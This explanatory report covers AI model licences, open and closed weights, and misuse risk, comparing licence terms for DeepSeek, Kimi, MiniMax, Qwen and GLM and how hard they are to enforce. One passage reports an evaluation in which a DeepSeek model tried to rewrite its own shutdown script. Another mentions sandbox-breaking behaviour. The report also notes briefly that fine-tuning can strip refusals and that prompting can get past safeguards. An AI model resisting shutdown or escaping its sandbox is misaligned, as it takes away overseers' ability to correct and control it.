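# AI model licences, access to model weights, and the risk of misuse

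## Licences and weights: two separate controls

A company that builds an artificial intelligence model can control its use in two ways. It can attach a licence, which sets the legal terms on which people may use the model. It can also keep the model's weights private. The weights are the file of numbers that training produces and that makes the model work. The two controls are independent. Some developers publish the weights under strict terms, while others sell the use of a model to almost anyone who will pay but never release the weights.

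People often confuse a model's licence with access to its weights. A model with a non-commercial licence can have weights that anyone can download, and a model sold worldwide can have weights that its developer keeps private. This confusion does the most harm in discussions of misuse, because someone planning a fraud or a cyberattack has little reason to obey a licence but will care whether they can get the weights.

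### What weights are, and why a copy is final

A language model calculates an output from an input, such as a question, and its weights are the numbers it uses in that calculation. A training program adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. After training, their values largely determine how the model behaves. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes weights in this way. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion weights for V4-Pro, the larger of its two V4 models.

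The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the model's weights takes only a download. Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them and enough hardware has the same model as the developer. The copy runs without a connection to the developer's servers, and the developer learns nothing about how people use it.

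The holder can change the model too. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of new examples, can adapt a model to a minority language or to a law firm's drafting style. It can also undo a model's trained refusals, and NTIA points out that whoever does this can pass the altered version on to everyone else.

A company that runs a chatbot usually filters the traffic on its own servers, and those filters are not included when it releases the model's weights. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that takes this into account. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company now requires one approval for putting a model online and a separate one for releasing its weights, and it will test each candidate for release with the filters off. About a week earlier, the evaluator Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model attempted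 to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. The tests concerned loss of control rather than misuse, but they give some idea of how much a filtered service and its bare weights can differ.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are released. Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people look for models and code, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. Removal does little against a determined one, who can find a saved or reposted copy. The French company Mistral AI once released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to escape any one party's control. Released models are also harder to fix. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, whereas the developer of a released one can only publish a better version and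 hope that people switch.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever its licence. A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a service or under contract. Most people use closed-weight models through hosted access, where the model runs on someone else's servers and the user reaches it through an app or a programming interface (API). The company running those servers is the host. It may be the developer or a third party that has downloaded an open-weight model and sells access to it.

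"Open weight" also requires less openness than "open source", though the press uses the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, reserves "open source" for models whose makers also publish the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it, under terms that let everyone use, study, modify and share the result. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains that weights alone allow a user to run and adapt a model but only partly to study it. The distinction matters little for misuse, which depends mainly on having the weights.

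### What a licence is

A licence combines a permission with conditions. For example, MiniMax (2026), another Chinese developer, opens the licence for its M2.7 model by allowing anyone who obtains a copy to use, modify and share the model for non-commercial purposes, and then lists what the user must and must not do in return.

A model licence can rest on copyright or contract. Copyright lets the owner of a work forbid others to copy it, and a licence lifts that prohibition for people who follow its conditions. Under a contract, the user accepts the terms, perhaps by clicking a button, and the developer can sue if the user breaks them. Developers often claim both. For example, MiniMax called an earlier licence an "Agreement" and granted rights in it under the company's "intellectual property or other rights". In either case, the licence depends on users' honesty or their fear of a lawsuit.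 It does not technically restrict the model, which runs the same if someone deletes the licence text from the download folder.

The word "licensing" also covers two other arrangements. One is a paid commercial agreement between a developer and a particular customer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, lets anyone download Kimi K3 and use it commercially. The main exception is that a company must sign a separate agreement if it sells access to models as a service and its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, passes $20 million in any twelve months. These details come from Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a survey of Chinese model licences whose title means roughly "Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free". The cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed that it has a commercial agreement with Moonshot, and its chief executive said the money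 pays for help with deployment and early access to the next model. DigitalOcean could have downloaded the K3 weights without the agreement, so it is paying for permission and service rather than for the weights.

A licence can also be a government permit, usually an export licence, which allows a company to send controlled goods or technology abroad. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed that developers obtain government approval before sharing frontier models internationally, although Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies. A state grants such a permit to an exporter, and the permit gives the eventual user no rights in the model. A developer may still need one however generous its own terms are. Used alone, "licence" normally means the developer's own terms.

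### Ways of reaching a model

People can use a model through six routes, listed here from most developer control to none.

1. Restricted hosted access. The developer runs the model and admits only users it has vetted. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 in this way. Security teams apply through a scheme that, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has had three tiers of access since October. Verified US government teams can also reach the model in a restricted region of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate.
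2. Public hosted access. Anyone can open an account, and the host applies its filters to everybody. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, in which case the customer gets a customised model to query and still no file.
3. Weights installed at a customer's site. A bank or ministry that will not send its data elsewhere pays to have the model on its own machines. The business can be large: Huxiu reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from such installations. When the model is otherwise closed, the developer now depends on the customer's honesty and security as well as its own.
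4. Gated download. The developer hands over the weights after a form, an application or an acceptance of terms. It might, for instance, give them to vetted researchers and withhold them from the public. The check happens once, at the handover.
5. Public download. Anyone can take the file, with or without reading the licence.
6. A leaked or stolen copy. The holder has the weights and no permission at all. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

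The important break comes between public hosted access and installation at a customer's site. Up to that point, every request passes through servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can refuse it, record it or close the account. From customer-site installation onward, someone else has the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes the same point about closed models, whose deployers can enforce their usage policies because they control the points of access.

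Published scales of openness sometimes mix the two controls. The scale in the *International AI Safety Report* runs from fully closed to fully open. Its early steps differ in who can access the model, but its last two both make the weights, data and code available for download and differ in whether the licence restricts use. A reader could easily mistake the use restriction for reduced access, but someone who has downloaded the files has the same access in both cases.

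Many models are available by several routes at once. DeepSeek offers V4 through its own API under one set of terms and as a download under the MIT licence, which is short, very permissive and originally written for software. Third parties also host the model. NVIDIA offers the August 2026 version as a trial service under its own terms, and its page for that version, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, lists the MIT licence as additional information. A user who dislikes one host's rules can try another host or run the downloaded model themselves, so in practice users are bound only by the least restrictive route.

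### Who may and who can

Since the two controls are independent, there are four combinations, and late 2026 supplies a model for each.

| | Developer keeps the weights | Developer releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive terms | Claude Mythos 5.2: mainly for organisations that Anthropic has approved | MiniMax M2.7: commercial use only with MiniMax's prior written authorisation |
| Permissive terms | Claude Fable 5.2: on general sale | DeepSeek V4-Pro: MIT licence, commercial use allowed |

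Mythos 5.2 is a little less exclusive than its entry suggests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude's enterprise customers can also use it inside a code-scanning product without joining the vetting programme. Fable 5.2 is permissive only in that the public can buy it. Its filters block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. MiniMax relaxed its terms two months after M2.7. Under the terms for its next model, M3, a product earning up to $20 million a year needs only a label and a one-time notice.

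A licence determines who is allowed to use a model, but preventing everyone else from using it requires control of the weights. Suppose a gang wants a model to write phishing emails. MiniMax's licence for M2.7 prohibits unauthorised commercial use, illegal content and harmful deception, but the gang can still download the model. It can just as easily download V4-Pro, whose MIT licence does not even forbid fraud. To use Fable 5.2, the gang has to send each request through servers where Anthropic can filter the text, look for patterns across requests and close the account. Fable is therefore far less exposed to this kind of misuse than M2.7, even though it is far more widely sold.

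NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Because Anthropic keeps the weights, it can give the public one version and vetted security teams another. MiniMax cannot do this with M2.7, because its weights can be downloaded from Hugging Face. One user asked on the model's page there whether they would need permission if they downloaded it and used it to write a commercial application, but they could download it without waiting for an answer.

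What people can do with a model is a matter of degree, whether the model is hosted or its weights are open. Users of hosted models sometimes get past the safeguards through prompting, and Anthropic says that others train rival models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale. This practice, called distillation, can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. People who download a model's weights may not have the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the graphics chips needed to run an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, at $256,000 or more, excluding servers. Renting hardware or using a third-party host is cheaper. A licence may have a small indirect effect on access here, since law-abiding hosts will not sell access to M2.7 without MiniMax's consent.

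### Misuse and misusers

Misuse means using a model to do serious harm to other people or to prepare for it. Documented cases include scams, blackmail, sexual images of people made without their consent, and help with cyberattacks. The most feared misuse is help in making biological or chemical weapons. Misuse is different from breach of licence. A start-up that builds a paid translation service on M2.7 without asking MiniMax breaches the licence but harms nobody, except perhaps MiniMax. A gang that uses V4-Pro for fraud commits a crime but does not breach the model's MIT licence.

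Misusers differ in what stops them. A casual user asks for something harmful out of curiosity or spite, has no special skill, and often gives up when the model refuses or there is no download link. A criminal wants money, has more patience, uses false names, and will follow a guide to removing safeguards if doing so is profitable. A state body, such as an intelligence service, can have its own engineers and data centres and little fear of foreign courts, and it may be able to steal unreleased weights.

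Of the four, a registered company has the most to lose from breaking a licence. It has an address, a bank account and a reputation, so a developer can find and sue it. Companies that break licences typically skip a fee or ignore a restriction, but some build harmful products, such as apps that use image models to make fake nudes.

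## What licence terms say and whom they bind

Model licences take most of their text from older software licences. They differ in a few clauses about money, attribution, competitors and forbidden uses, which a developer can combine as it likes. Most of these clauses affect only companies, and several affect only very large ones.

### Licences with no conditions on use

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell a model, provided that every copy carries the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0, the other common choice, is similar but adds an explicit permission to use the developer's patents. That permission ends if the user brings a patent lawsuit over the work. Both licences disclaim warranties and limit the developer's liability.

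Open-source licences help a model spread because companies can adopt it without negotiating. They do not forbid fraud, weapons work or any other purpose. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour. A licence that the Initiative approves must therefore give a weapons maker the same permissions as a school, and a developer who adds a ban on particular uses can no longer properly call the licence open source.

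### Money, credit and competitors

The strictest commercial clause bans commercial use. Black Forest Labs, a German developer, released its image model FLUX.1 [dev] on non-commercial terms, and MiniMax did the same with M2.7 in April 2026. MiniMax defined commercial use as anything "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". It allowed free use for personal projects, including coding on one's own machine, and for non-profit and academic work. Such terms let hobbyists and researchers try a model while the developer keeps the paying customers for itself.

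On the model's Hugging Face page, Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, gave a further reason. He wrote that other companies had been hosting poor copies of MiniMax's models. Some had compressed the models too heavily or swapped in something else without telling users, he said, and disappointed users blamed MiniMax. Commenters replied that trademark law suited this problem better, since MiniMax could let anyone host the model but forbid bad hosts from using its name.

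Others could not tell where personal use ended. One imagined a hobbyist who uses M2.7 to fix a Linux bug and submits the fix, which cloud companies then run on their servers. Lee assured them that personal use came with "no strings attached", although the licence's list of prohibited uses applies to hobbyists too.

A licence can set a user threshold so that only large companies have to negotiate. Meta's licences for its Llama models required separate permission from any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. The clause therefore applied to a few companies that were already very large, but not to any start-up that passed the limit later.

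Mistral's December 2025 licence for Devstral 2, a coding model, withdraws all rights from any company whose global revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month (quoted in Willison, 2026, *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*). A company over that limit cannot use the model, even internally, without a separate deal.

Requirements to display a model's name are much easier to obey. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added sentence, reproduced in the licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB. That sentence required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" in its interface. The developer gets free advertising from its most successful users, and the requirement doesn't apply to anyone else.

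Some developers also forbid users to train competing models. An earlier MiniMax licence on Hugging Face barred people from using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", wording that Meta had used for Llama 2. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), a guide by a firm of software analysts, calls such terms a "competitive defense". Public safety is a weak reason to ban distillation (training a model on another model's output) when the original's weights are open. A distilled copy might lack the original's safeguards, but anyone who wants a version without them can alter the weights directly.

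A licence can also exclude whole countries. MiniMax does not license its video model H3 in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, although organisations there can apply for permission. According to Huxiu, the company attributed the US exclusion to a lawsuit by Hollywood studios and the others to unsettled regulation. Both reasons concern MiniMax's own legal risk.

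### The Kimi K3 licence, clause by clause

Moonshot AI published the Kimi K3 weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on 27 July 2026. The licence on its *Kimi-K3* page is based on the MIT wording and lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, subject to five numbered clauses.

Clause 1 requires users to keep the copyright notice and obey applicable law. Clause 5 disclaims liability. The other three clauses divide users by business and size.

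Clause 2 requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. It applies to a company that meets two conditions. First, the company or an affiliate, such as a parent or subsidiary, must run a "Model as a Service" business. Moonshot defines this as giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". An app with a model built into one feature does not count, and neither does a service that only relays requests to someone else's copy. Second, the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to K3, must have passed the $20 million threshold. A company that meets both conditions needs the agreement for every commercial use of K3, not only hosting.

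Clause 3 keeps the naming duty from K2 with the same thresholds. Its $20 million threshold is for monthly revenue, while the $20 million threshold in clause 2 is for yearly revenue. Clause 4 exempts internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners from both clauses. Use is internal if no outsider receives the model, its outputs or its capabilities.

Suppose that five different parties download K3.

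A manufacturer that runs K3 on its own servers to summarise documents for its staff needs no agreement, however large it is, because the summaries stay inside the company. If it sent K3's drafts to customers, it would lose the exemption for internal use, but clause 2 would still not apply, since the manufacturer does not sell access to models.

A start-up that sells access to K3 through an API and has $19 million in annual revenue meets the first test but not the second, so it can host the model without Moonshot's permission. It would cross the threshold if its revenue grew a little or if a larger group bought it, because the group's revenue would then count.

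A large cloud company that wants to do the same passes both tests before it earns anything from K3, because it already has billions in revenue from other services. It must sign the agreement before it offers the model to customers. It also needs the agreement to put K3 inside a shopping app, because the clause covers every commercial purpose. Its employees can still use the model internally for free.

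If a fraud gang uses K3 to write phishing emails but does not host the model for others, clause 2 does not apply. The gang breaches clause 1 by breaking the law, but fraud is already a crime, so the breach only means that Moonshot could also sue the gang if it could find them.

A foreign military laboratory that uses K3 to analyse surveillance images complies with the whole licence if the work is internal and legal in the laboratory's own country. Moonshot's licence does not ban military work or list any forbidden purposes.

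Of the five, only the cloud company has to change its plans, which fits the purpose outside observers see in the clause. Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, point out that other companies have been earning money by hosting Chinese models whose developers paid for the training. They call the $20 million threshold "comically low" and think almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

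The threshold looks less low in China, where SiliconFlow, the country's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu. The clause mainly affects giants there, such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. Moonshot has since sought a share of revenue from the big American cloud companies. The clause has not kept hosts away. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights.

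The agreement could indirectly affect security by making it easier for the US government to stop American hosts from offering K3. Webster and Xu explain that an American host that only downloads a Chinese model may be receiving information, which the government would struggle to prohibit. A host that signs a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with a Chinese company, which the government could stop through sanctions or the Commerce Department's powers over transactions with foreign adversaries. This might remove K3 from American clouds, but it would not affect people who already run the model themselves.

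Moonshot kept the same two commercial conditions for K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026, except that large products must now display the new model's name. Metro Libre reports that the company also removed cybersecurity material from the training data to limit misuse, and that the resulting model solved 81% of the problems in a hard hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro starts with this less capable version, whether or not they read the licence.

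### The turn to revenue clauses in 2026

Chinese developers made their licences more permissive during 2025. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) traces the change to DeepSeek, which replaced its custom licence with MIT when it released R1. Many other Chinese companies then adopted MIT or Apache 2.0. By September 2026, several of the Chinese companies with the strongest models were adding conditions again, while Google and Meta had moved to Apache 2.0.

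The new clauses differ in whom they catch and in what revenue they count.

| Model | Who needs the developer's approval | Revenue counted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Every commercial user | No threshold |
| MiniMax M3 | Sellers of products that earn over $20 million a year | The products' own |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with over $20 million in 12 months | The whole group's |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts and sellers of "AI work assistants" with over $50 million in 12 months | The whole group's |
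| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | All hosts and sellers of "AI work assistants" | No threshold |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts with over $10 billion in 12 months | The whole group's |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody | None |

MiniMax and Moonshot both use a figure of $20 million in their licences, but the effects are quite different. Suppose a large cloud company earns $1 million a year from a service. If the service runs on M3, the company has to label it and send MiniMax a one-time notice. If the service gives customers access to K3, the company has to negotiate an agreement with Moonshot. Some hosts are more cautious than the terms require. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* page describes M3 as ready for "non-commercial use", although the licence allows small businesses to sell products built on it.

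Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, also used its licence to protect particular products. Huxiu reports that the Qwen3.8-Max terms define an "AI work assistant" as a coding or office tool and give Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation and shopping apps fall outside the clause. About two weeks later, the company dropped the revenue threshold for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so the licence on Hugging Face requires even the smallest host to get separate permission before any commercial use.

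The smaller Qwen3.8-27B remains under Apache 2.0. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, Alibaba says the model can run on consumer hardware, and in compressed form even on a laptop. The company's loosest terms cover a model that a criminal could easily run at home. This makes commercial sense, because small models attract developers and few cloud companies will make much money from hosting them, but a licence written to prevent misuse would be unlikely to put its loosest terms on a model that is so easy to run privately.

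Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, requires the largest hosts of GLM-5.3 to pass its "security review" before they use the model commercially, and it decides what the review involves. This clause looks more like a safety measure, but it exempts every company below $10 billion, and a developer worried about careless hosts would have more reason to examine small, little-known ones. The rest of the licence follows MIT almost word for word, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Brand and Lambert object that the English text does not define "affiliates", so a company on the edge of a large group cannot be sure whether it needs the review. The Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines.

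DeepSeek kept the MIT licence and sought revenue from its API instead. On 13 August it released the new V4-Pro weights and raised its peak API price for output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens (the fragments of text by which hosts charge). According to leaked notes cited by Huxiu, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that third parties could not match the company's running costs. If he is right, DeepSeek can give away the weights and still win the customers. Zhipu likewise released GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT, hoping that wide use would bring paying customers to its own services.

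Permissive terms probably increase downloads, though the figures cannot show by how much. Forkast reports 4.65 million downloads for the MIT-licensed DeepSeek V4-Flash and 2.78 million for Kimi K3, and blames K3's licence for the gap. But V4-Flash is also smaller and far easier to run. K3's total matters more for assessing misuse, because it shows that the model's weights circulated very widely despite a restrictive licence.

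### Use restrictions

Use restrictions deal directly with misuse. The best-known family of licences containing them is the Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, which the research project BigScience used for its language model BLOOM in 2022. A variant, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, covers the image generator Stable Diffusion. The "open" versions let people use and sell a model freely except for a list of forbidden purposes, and anyone who passes the model on must bind the next user to the same list. Stable Diffusion's list includes deception, discrimination, exploitation, the misuse of personal data and some medical and legal uses.

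Meta wrote an acceptable use policy into the Llama licence, so a user who breaks the policy can lose the right to use the model. The policy prohibits illegal and harmful activity, deception and military work, but Chinese military researchers have used Llama anyway. MiniMax attached a shorter list of prohibited uses to both M2.7 and M3, covering illegal content, harm to minors, malicious falsehoods, hate speech and support for "any military purpose". A military laboratory that complied with the K3 licence would therefore be in breach if it switched to M3.

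Most popular models have no list of prohibited uses. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026, reading their licences and their model cards, which are developers' published descriptions of their models. Of these models, 17.8% had a custom licence containing use restrictions. A further 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy, bringing the total with use restrictions to 21.2%. Permissive licences covered 61.4%, and 15% had no explicit licence.

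The total depends on whether one counts Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba publishes the policy on its website, but the researchers left it out because neither the licences nor the model cards refer to it. A user could therefore download a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 and never learn that the policy existed. Including it would raise the share of the sample with some written restriction to about 40%.

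The sample also predates much of the 2026 licensing change. It weights models by popularity, so it includes many older ones whose terms will not change. Google and Meta's move to Apache 2.0 removes two of the main sources of use restrictions among new releases. DeepSeek had already made a similar change. V4-Pro's MIT licence has no ban on military use, unlike DeepSeek's former custom licence.

Chae and colleagues favour use restrictions and want developers to build standard ones into licences designed for models. They accept that lawsuits will be difficult and rest much of their case on other effects. A written list of restrictions can establish shared standards of conduct even where no court will enforce it. Researchers and companies can proceed with confidence because they know which uses the developer accepts. Users can cite the list when they report a forbidden use, and a platform such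 as Hugging Face can use it as grounds to remove a model that people repeatedly misuse. Chae and colleagues would also make people acknowledge the rules before downloading a model, which might deter some casual wrongdoers.

These effects reach honest users and platforms that can refuse service, but they hardly reach a gang that runs its own copy in private. No one has shown how much misuse such lists prevent. Chae and colleagues leave that question to future research. They suggest comparing misuse rates across models with different rules, but warn that cause and effect would be hard to separate.

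Critics object that the lists are vague and that private companies write them alone. A 2024 study by Klyman, cited by Chae and colleagues, found that prohibited uses vary considerably between developers, who disclose little about enforcement. Klyman considers such restrictions defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the prohibited conduct is wrong. A ban on exploiting children meets that standard, but MiniMax's ban on supporting "any military purpose" does not, since many people regard national defence as legitimate and the phrase has no obvious limit. For example, a company that makes scheduling software for hospitals might wonder whether it could sell a version built on M3 to an army clinic.

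## Enforcing a licence against someone who has the weights

To enforce a use restriction, a developer has to find out that someone broke it, identify that person, sue them in a court with jurisdiction over them, prove a right that the court will uphold, and win a remedy with a practical effect. Enforcement fails if any step fails. A developer has a fair chance against a company that openly sells access to the developer's model, but very little chance against a gang with a private copy.

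### Finding the breach and the person responsible

A developer cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of its model. Henderson and Lemley (2025) conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the developer can enforce its terms only by watching for misuse in the outside world and going to court.

Misuse of a text model often leaves little trace. The wording of a phishing email rarely shows which model wrote it, let alone whose copy was used. The developer might learn of the breach only if police seized the sender's computers and told it what they found. Commercial breaches are easier to spot, because a cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise it.

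A developer that finds a breach may not be able to tell who committed it. People can download public weights without giving a name, and a gated download records whatever name the applicant types. If that applicant passes the file to someone else, the developer has no record of the new holder.

Courts also have limited reach. If the gang lives in one country and its victims in another, a Chinese developer might find that neither its home courts nor the victims' can make the gang pay. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court accepted a case about AI training that took place in the United States. But according to *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, only collecting societies, which manage rights for musicians and other creators, can use this route, and only where there is a link to a German case. A model developer could not use it to pursue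 a fraudster.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Even if the defendant is in court, the developer must show that it has an enforceable right. Software companies usually rely on copyright, which binds everyone, including people who never agreed to a licence. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably does not cover model weights in the United States.

Henderson and Lemley's main argument against copyright in model weights is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office announced in March 2023 that it would not register material that a machine produces without creative human input. It compared prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, since the person says what to depict but the machine determines how. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights, because developers choose the data and the training method, but the training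 program sets the billions of individual numbers automatically.

They also argue that weights are functional. US copyright law excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, whatever form it is written in. Weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, so they may fall under this exclusion even if a court accepts that a human wrote them.

One argument for protecting weights is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot easily read that either. Someone who downloads a model also copies the whole file, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, whereas weights have no such original. This difference seems real, though a judge might care more about the money and skill that go into training a model.

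A developer could instead claim copyright in the training data as a collection, or in the code that runs the model. US law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged it creatively, but most developers took their data from the internet, and they do much of their filtering automatically. The finished model also rarely resembles any particular item in the data. The developer has a stronger claim to the code, but this helps little because users can run the same weights with other software.

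A developer could even train a model to memorise text the developer wrote, then claim copyright in the copy inside the weights. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try this, because it would support the authors and musicians who are suing AI companies over memorised works. Courts disagree about those claims. The High Court in London dismissed a claim by the picture agency Getty Images because it found that the weights of Stable Diffusion do not contain copies of its training works. Within days a Munich court reached the opposite view about memorised works, as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports. Both cases concerned other people's rights in a model, and neither settled whether a developer owns its own weights.

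Even if copyright protects the weights, it might not let a developer enforce a licence's ban on fraud. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the copyright permission, from covenants, which are separate promises. A developer can sue for infringement only over a broken condition, and the condition has to relate to the rights that copyright gives, such as copying. A promise not to deceive people has little to do with copying, so a court may well treat it as a covenant, which the developer would need a contract to enforce.

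### OpenMDW and the doubt about copyright

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, has written a licence to deal with these doubts. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* quotes Michael Dolan, the foundation's head of legal programmes, as saying that a file of weights is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable works. He worries that a company receiving such a file under an ordinary copyright licence cannot tell whether it has all the rights it needs.

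The foundation's answer is OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights). The Linux Foundation (2026) released the current version, 1.1, on 28 May. It permits people to use the model and everything that comes with it "without restriction", under any copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights that may exist. Anyone who passes the material on must keep the licence text and notices. Anyone who sues claiming that the material infringes a patent or copyright loses their rights under the licence, unless they are responding to a lawsuit. The licence places no conditions on the model's outputs.

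OpenMDW gives users permission under any copyright in the weights, and they need no permission if courts decide there is none. A ban in a restrictive licence, by contrast, has no force unless the developer has a right to enforce it. OpenMDW therefore removes this uncertainty for companies that want to use a model, but it gives developers no power over misuse. It also doesn't settle disputes like the one in Munich, because it makes users responsible for clearing other people's rights.

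In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) asked the Open Source Initiative on 13 August to approve the OpenMDW licence. By then NVIDIA was using it for 19 models, including some in its Nemotron and Cosmos families. The lawyer Pamela Chestek replied with the objection that a licensor could end a user's rights "at the licensor's whim". Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that he saw no "compelling reason" to choose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0.

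### When the terms form a contract

A developer without copyright in the weights can still sue for breach of contract, but only if the defendant agreed to a contract. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which the user must click to accept, but generally not "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted on a website. A notice beside a sign-up button, saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms, falls between the two.

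Meta and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, use clickwrap agreements on their official download pages, so people who download the models there probably have a contract with the developer. Many others get the same models from copies they can download without agreeing to anything, and Henderson and Lemley note that uploaders regularly change or leave out the licence.

A contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose a student accepts Meta's terms, downloads a Llama model, and puts a copy on a file-sharing site without the licence. A gang then uses that copy for fraud. Meta may have a claim against the student for leaving out the terms, but it has no contract claim against the gang, which never agreed to them. If Meta held a copyright in the weights, it could pursue the gang as well.

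In the United States, a developer also faces the problem of preemption, because federal copyright law can override contract claims that are in substance copyright claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to use a contract to control copying. An appeals court in Chicago had been more willing to enforce contracts in a 1996 decision, which many courts follow. The outcome could therefore depend on where the developer sues.

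Use restrictions have a better chance of surviving copyright preemption than most other licence terms. A ban on training rival models looks like an attempt to control copying, and Henderson and Lemley expect it to fare worst. A ban on impersonating people protects privacy and reputation, which copyright law does not cover. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific bans to do best.

Other laws offer little help. The main US computer-crime statute punishes people who enter parts of a system they have no right to enter, but someone who holds an open-weight model already has all of it. US law also forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but in the Copyright Office's view, getting round a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, does not break such a lock.

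### How often the terms get lost

Two large audits, both mainly from the same group at Queen's University in Canada, show what happens to licence terms as models pass from one user to the next.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected licence information for 1.6 million models and about 365,000 datasets on Hugging Face. To see what happened when people built models into software, they took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that named them. They then analysed the code to check that it ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment, which left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models.

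The researchers then compared the licences of linked models and projects, and judged that 128,568 of the 362,424 links (35.5%) broke the model's terms. In 84.9% of these violations, the model had a licence written specially for AI, often with use restrictions, while the project had a permissive licence such as MIT. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences were to projects with the same kind of licence.

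The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a violation. The researchers treated AI-specific licences as requiring projects to carry the original terms. When they used the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, which do not cover such requirements, the rate fell to 3.2%. The stricter rules may also count some harmless cases, because many GitHub projects contain only code that downloads a model from Hugging Face when it runs, and an MIT licence on that code does not necessarily apply to the model.

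Most of the violations look careless rather than deliberate. The researchers blame convenience, limited knowledge of licences and perhaps platform defaults, and estimate that developers could fix 86.4% of the violations at this stage by choosing a different licence. The audit did not examine what the projects were for. It would count a student who used a restricted model in a recipe app and put an MIT licence on it, but miss a gang's private phishing tool. It does show how easily an honest person can receive a model without learning that some uses are forbidden, which makes it harder for the model's developer to claim that this person agreed to the licence.

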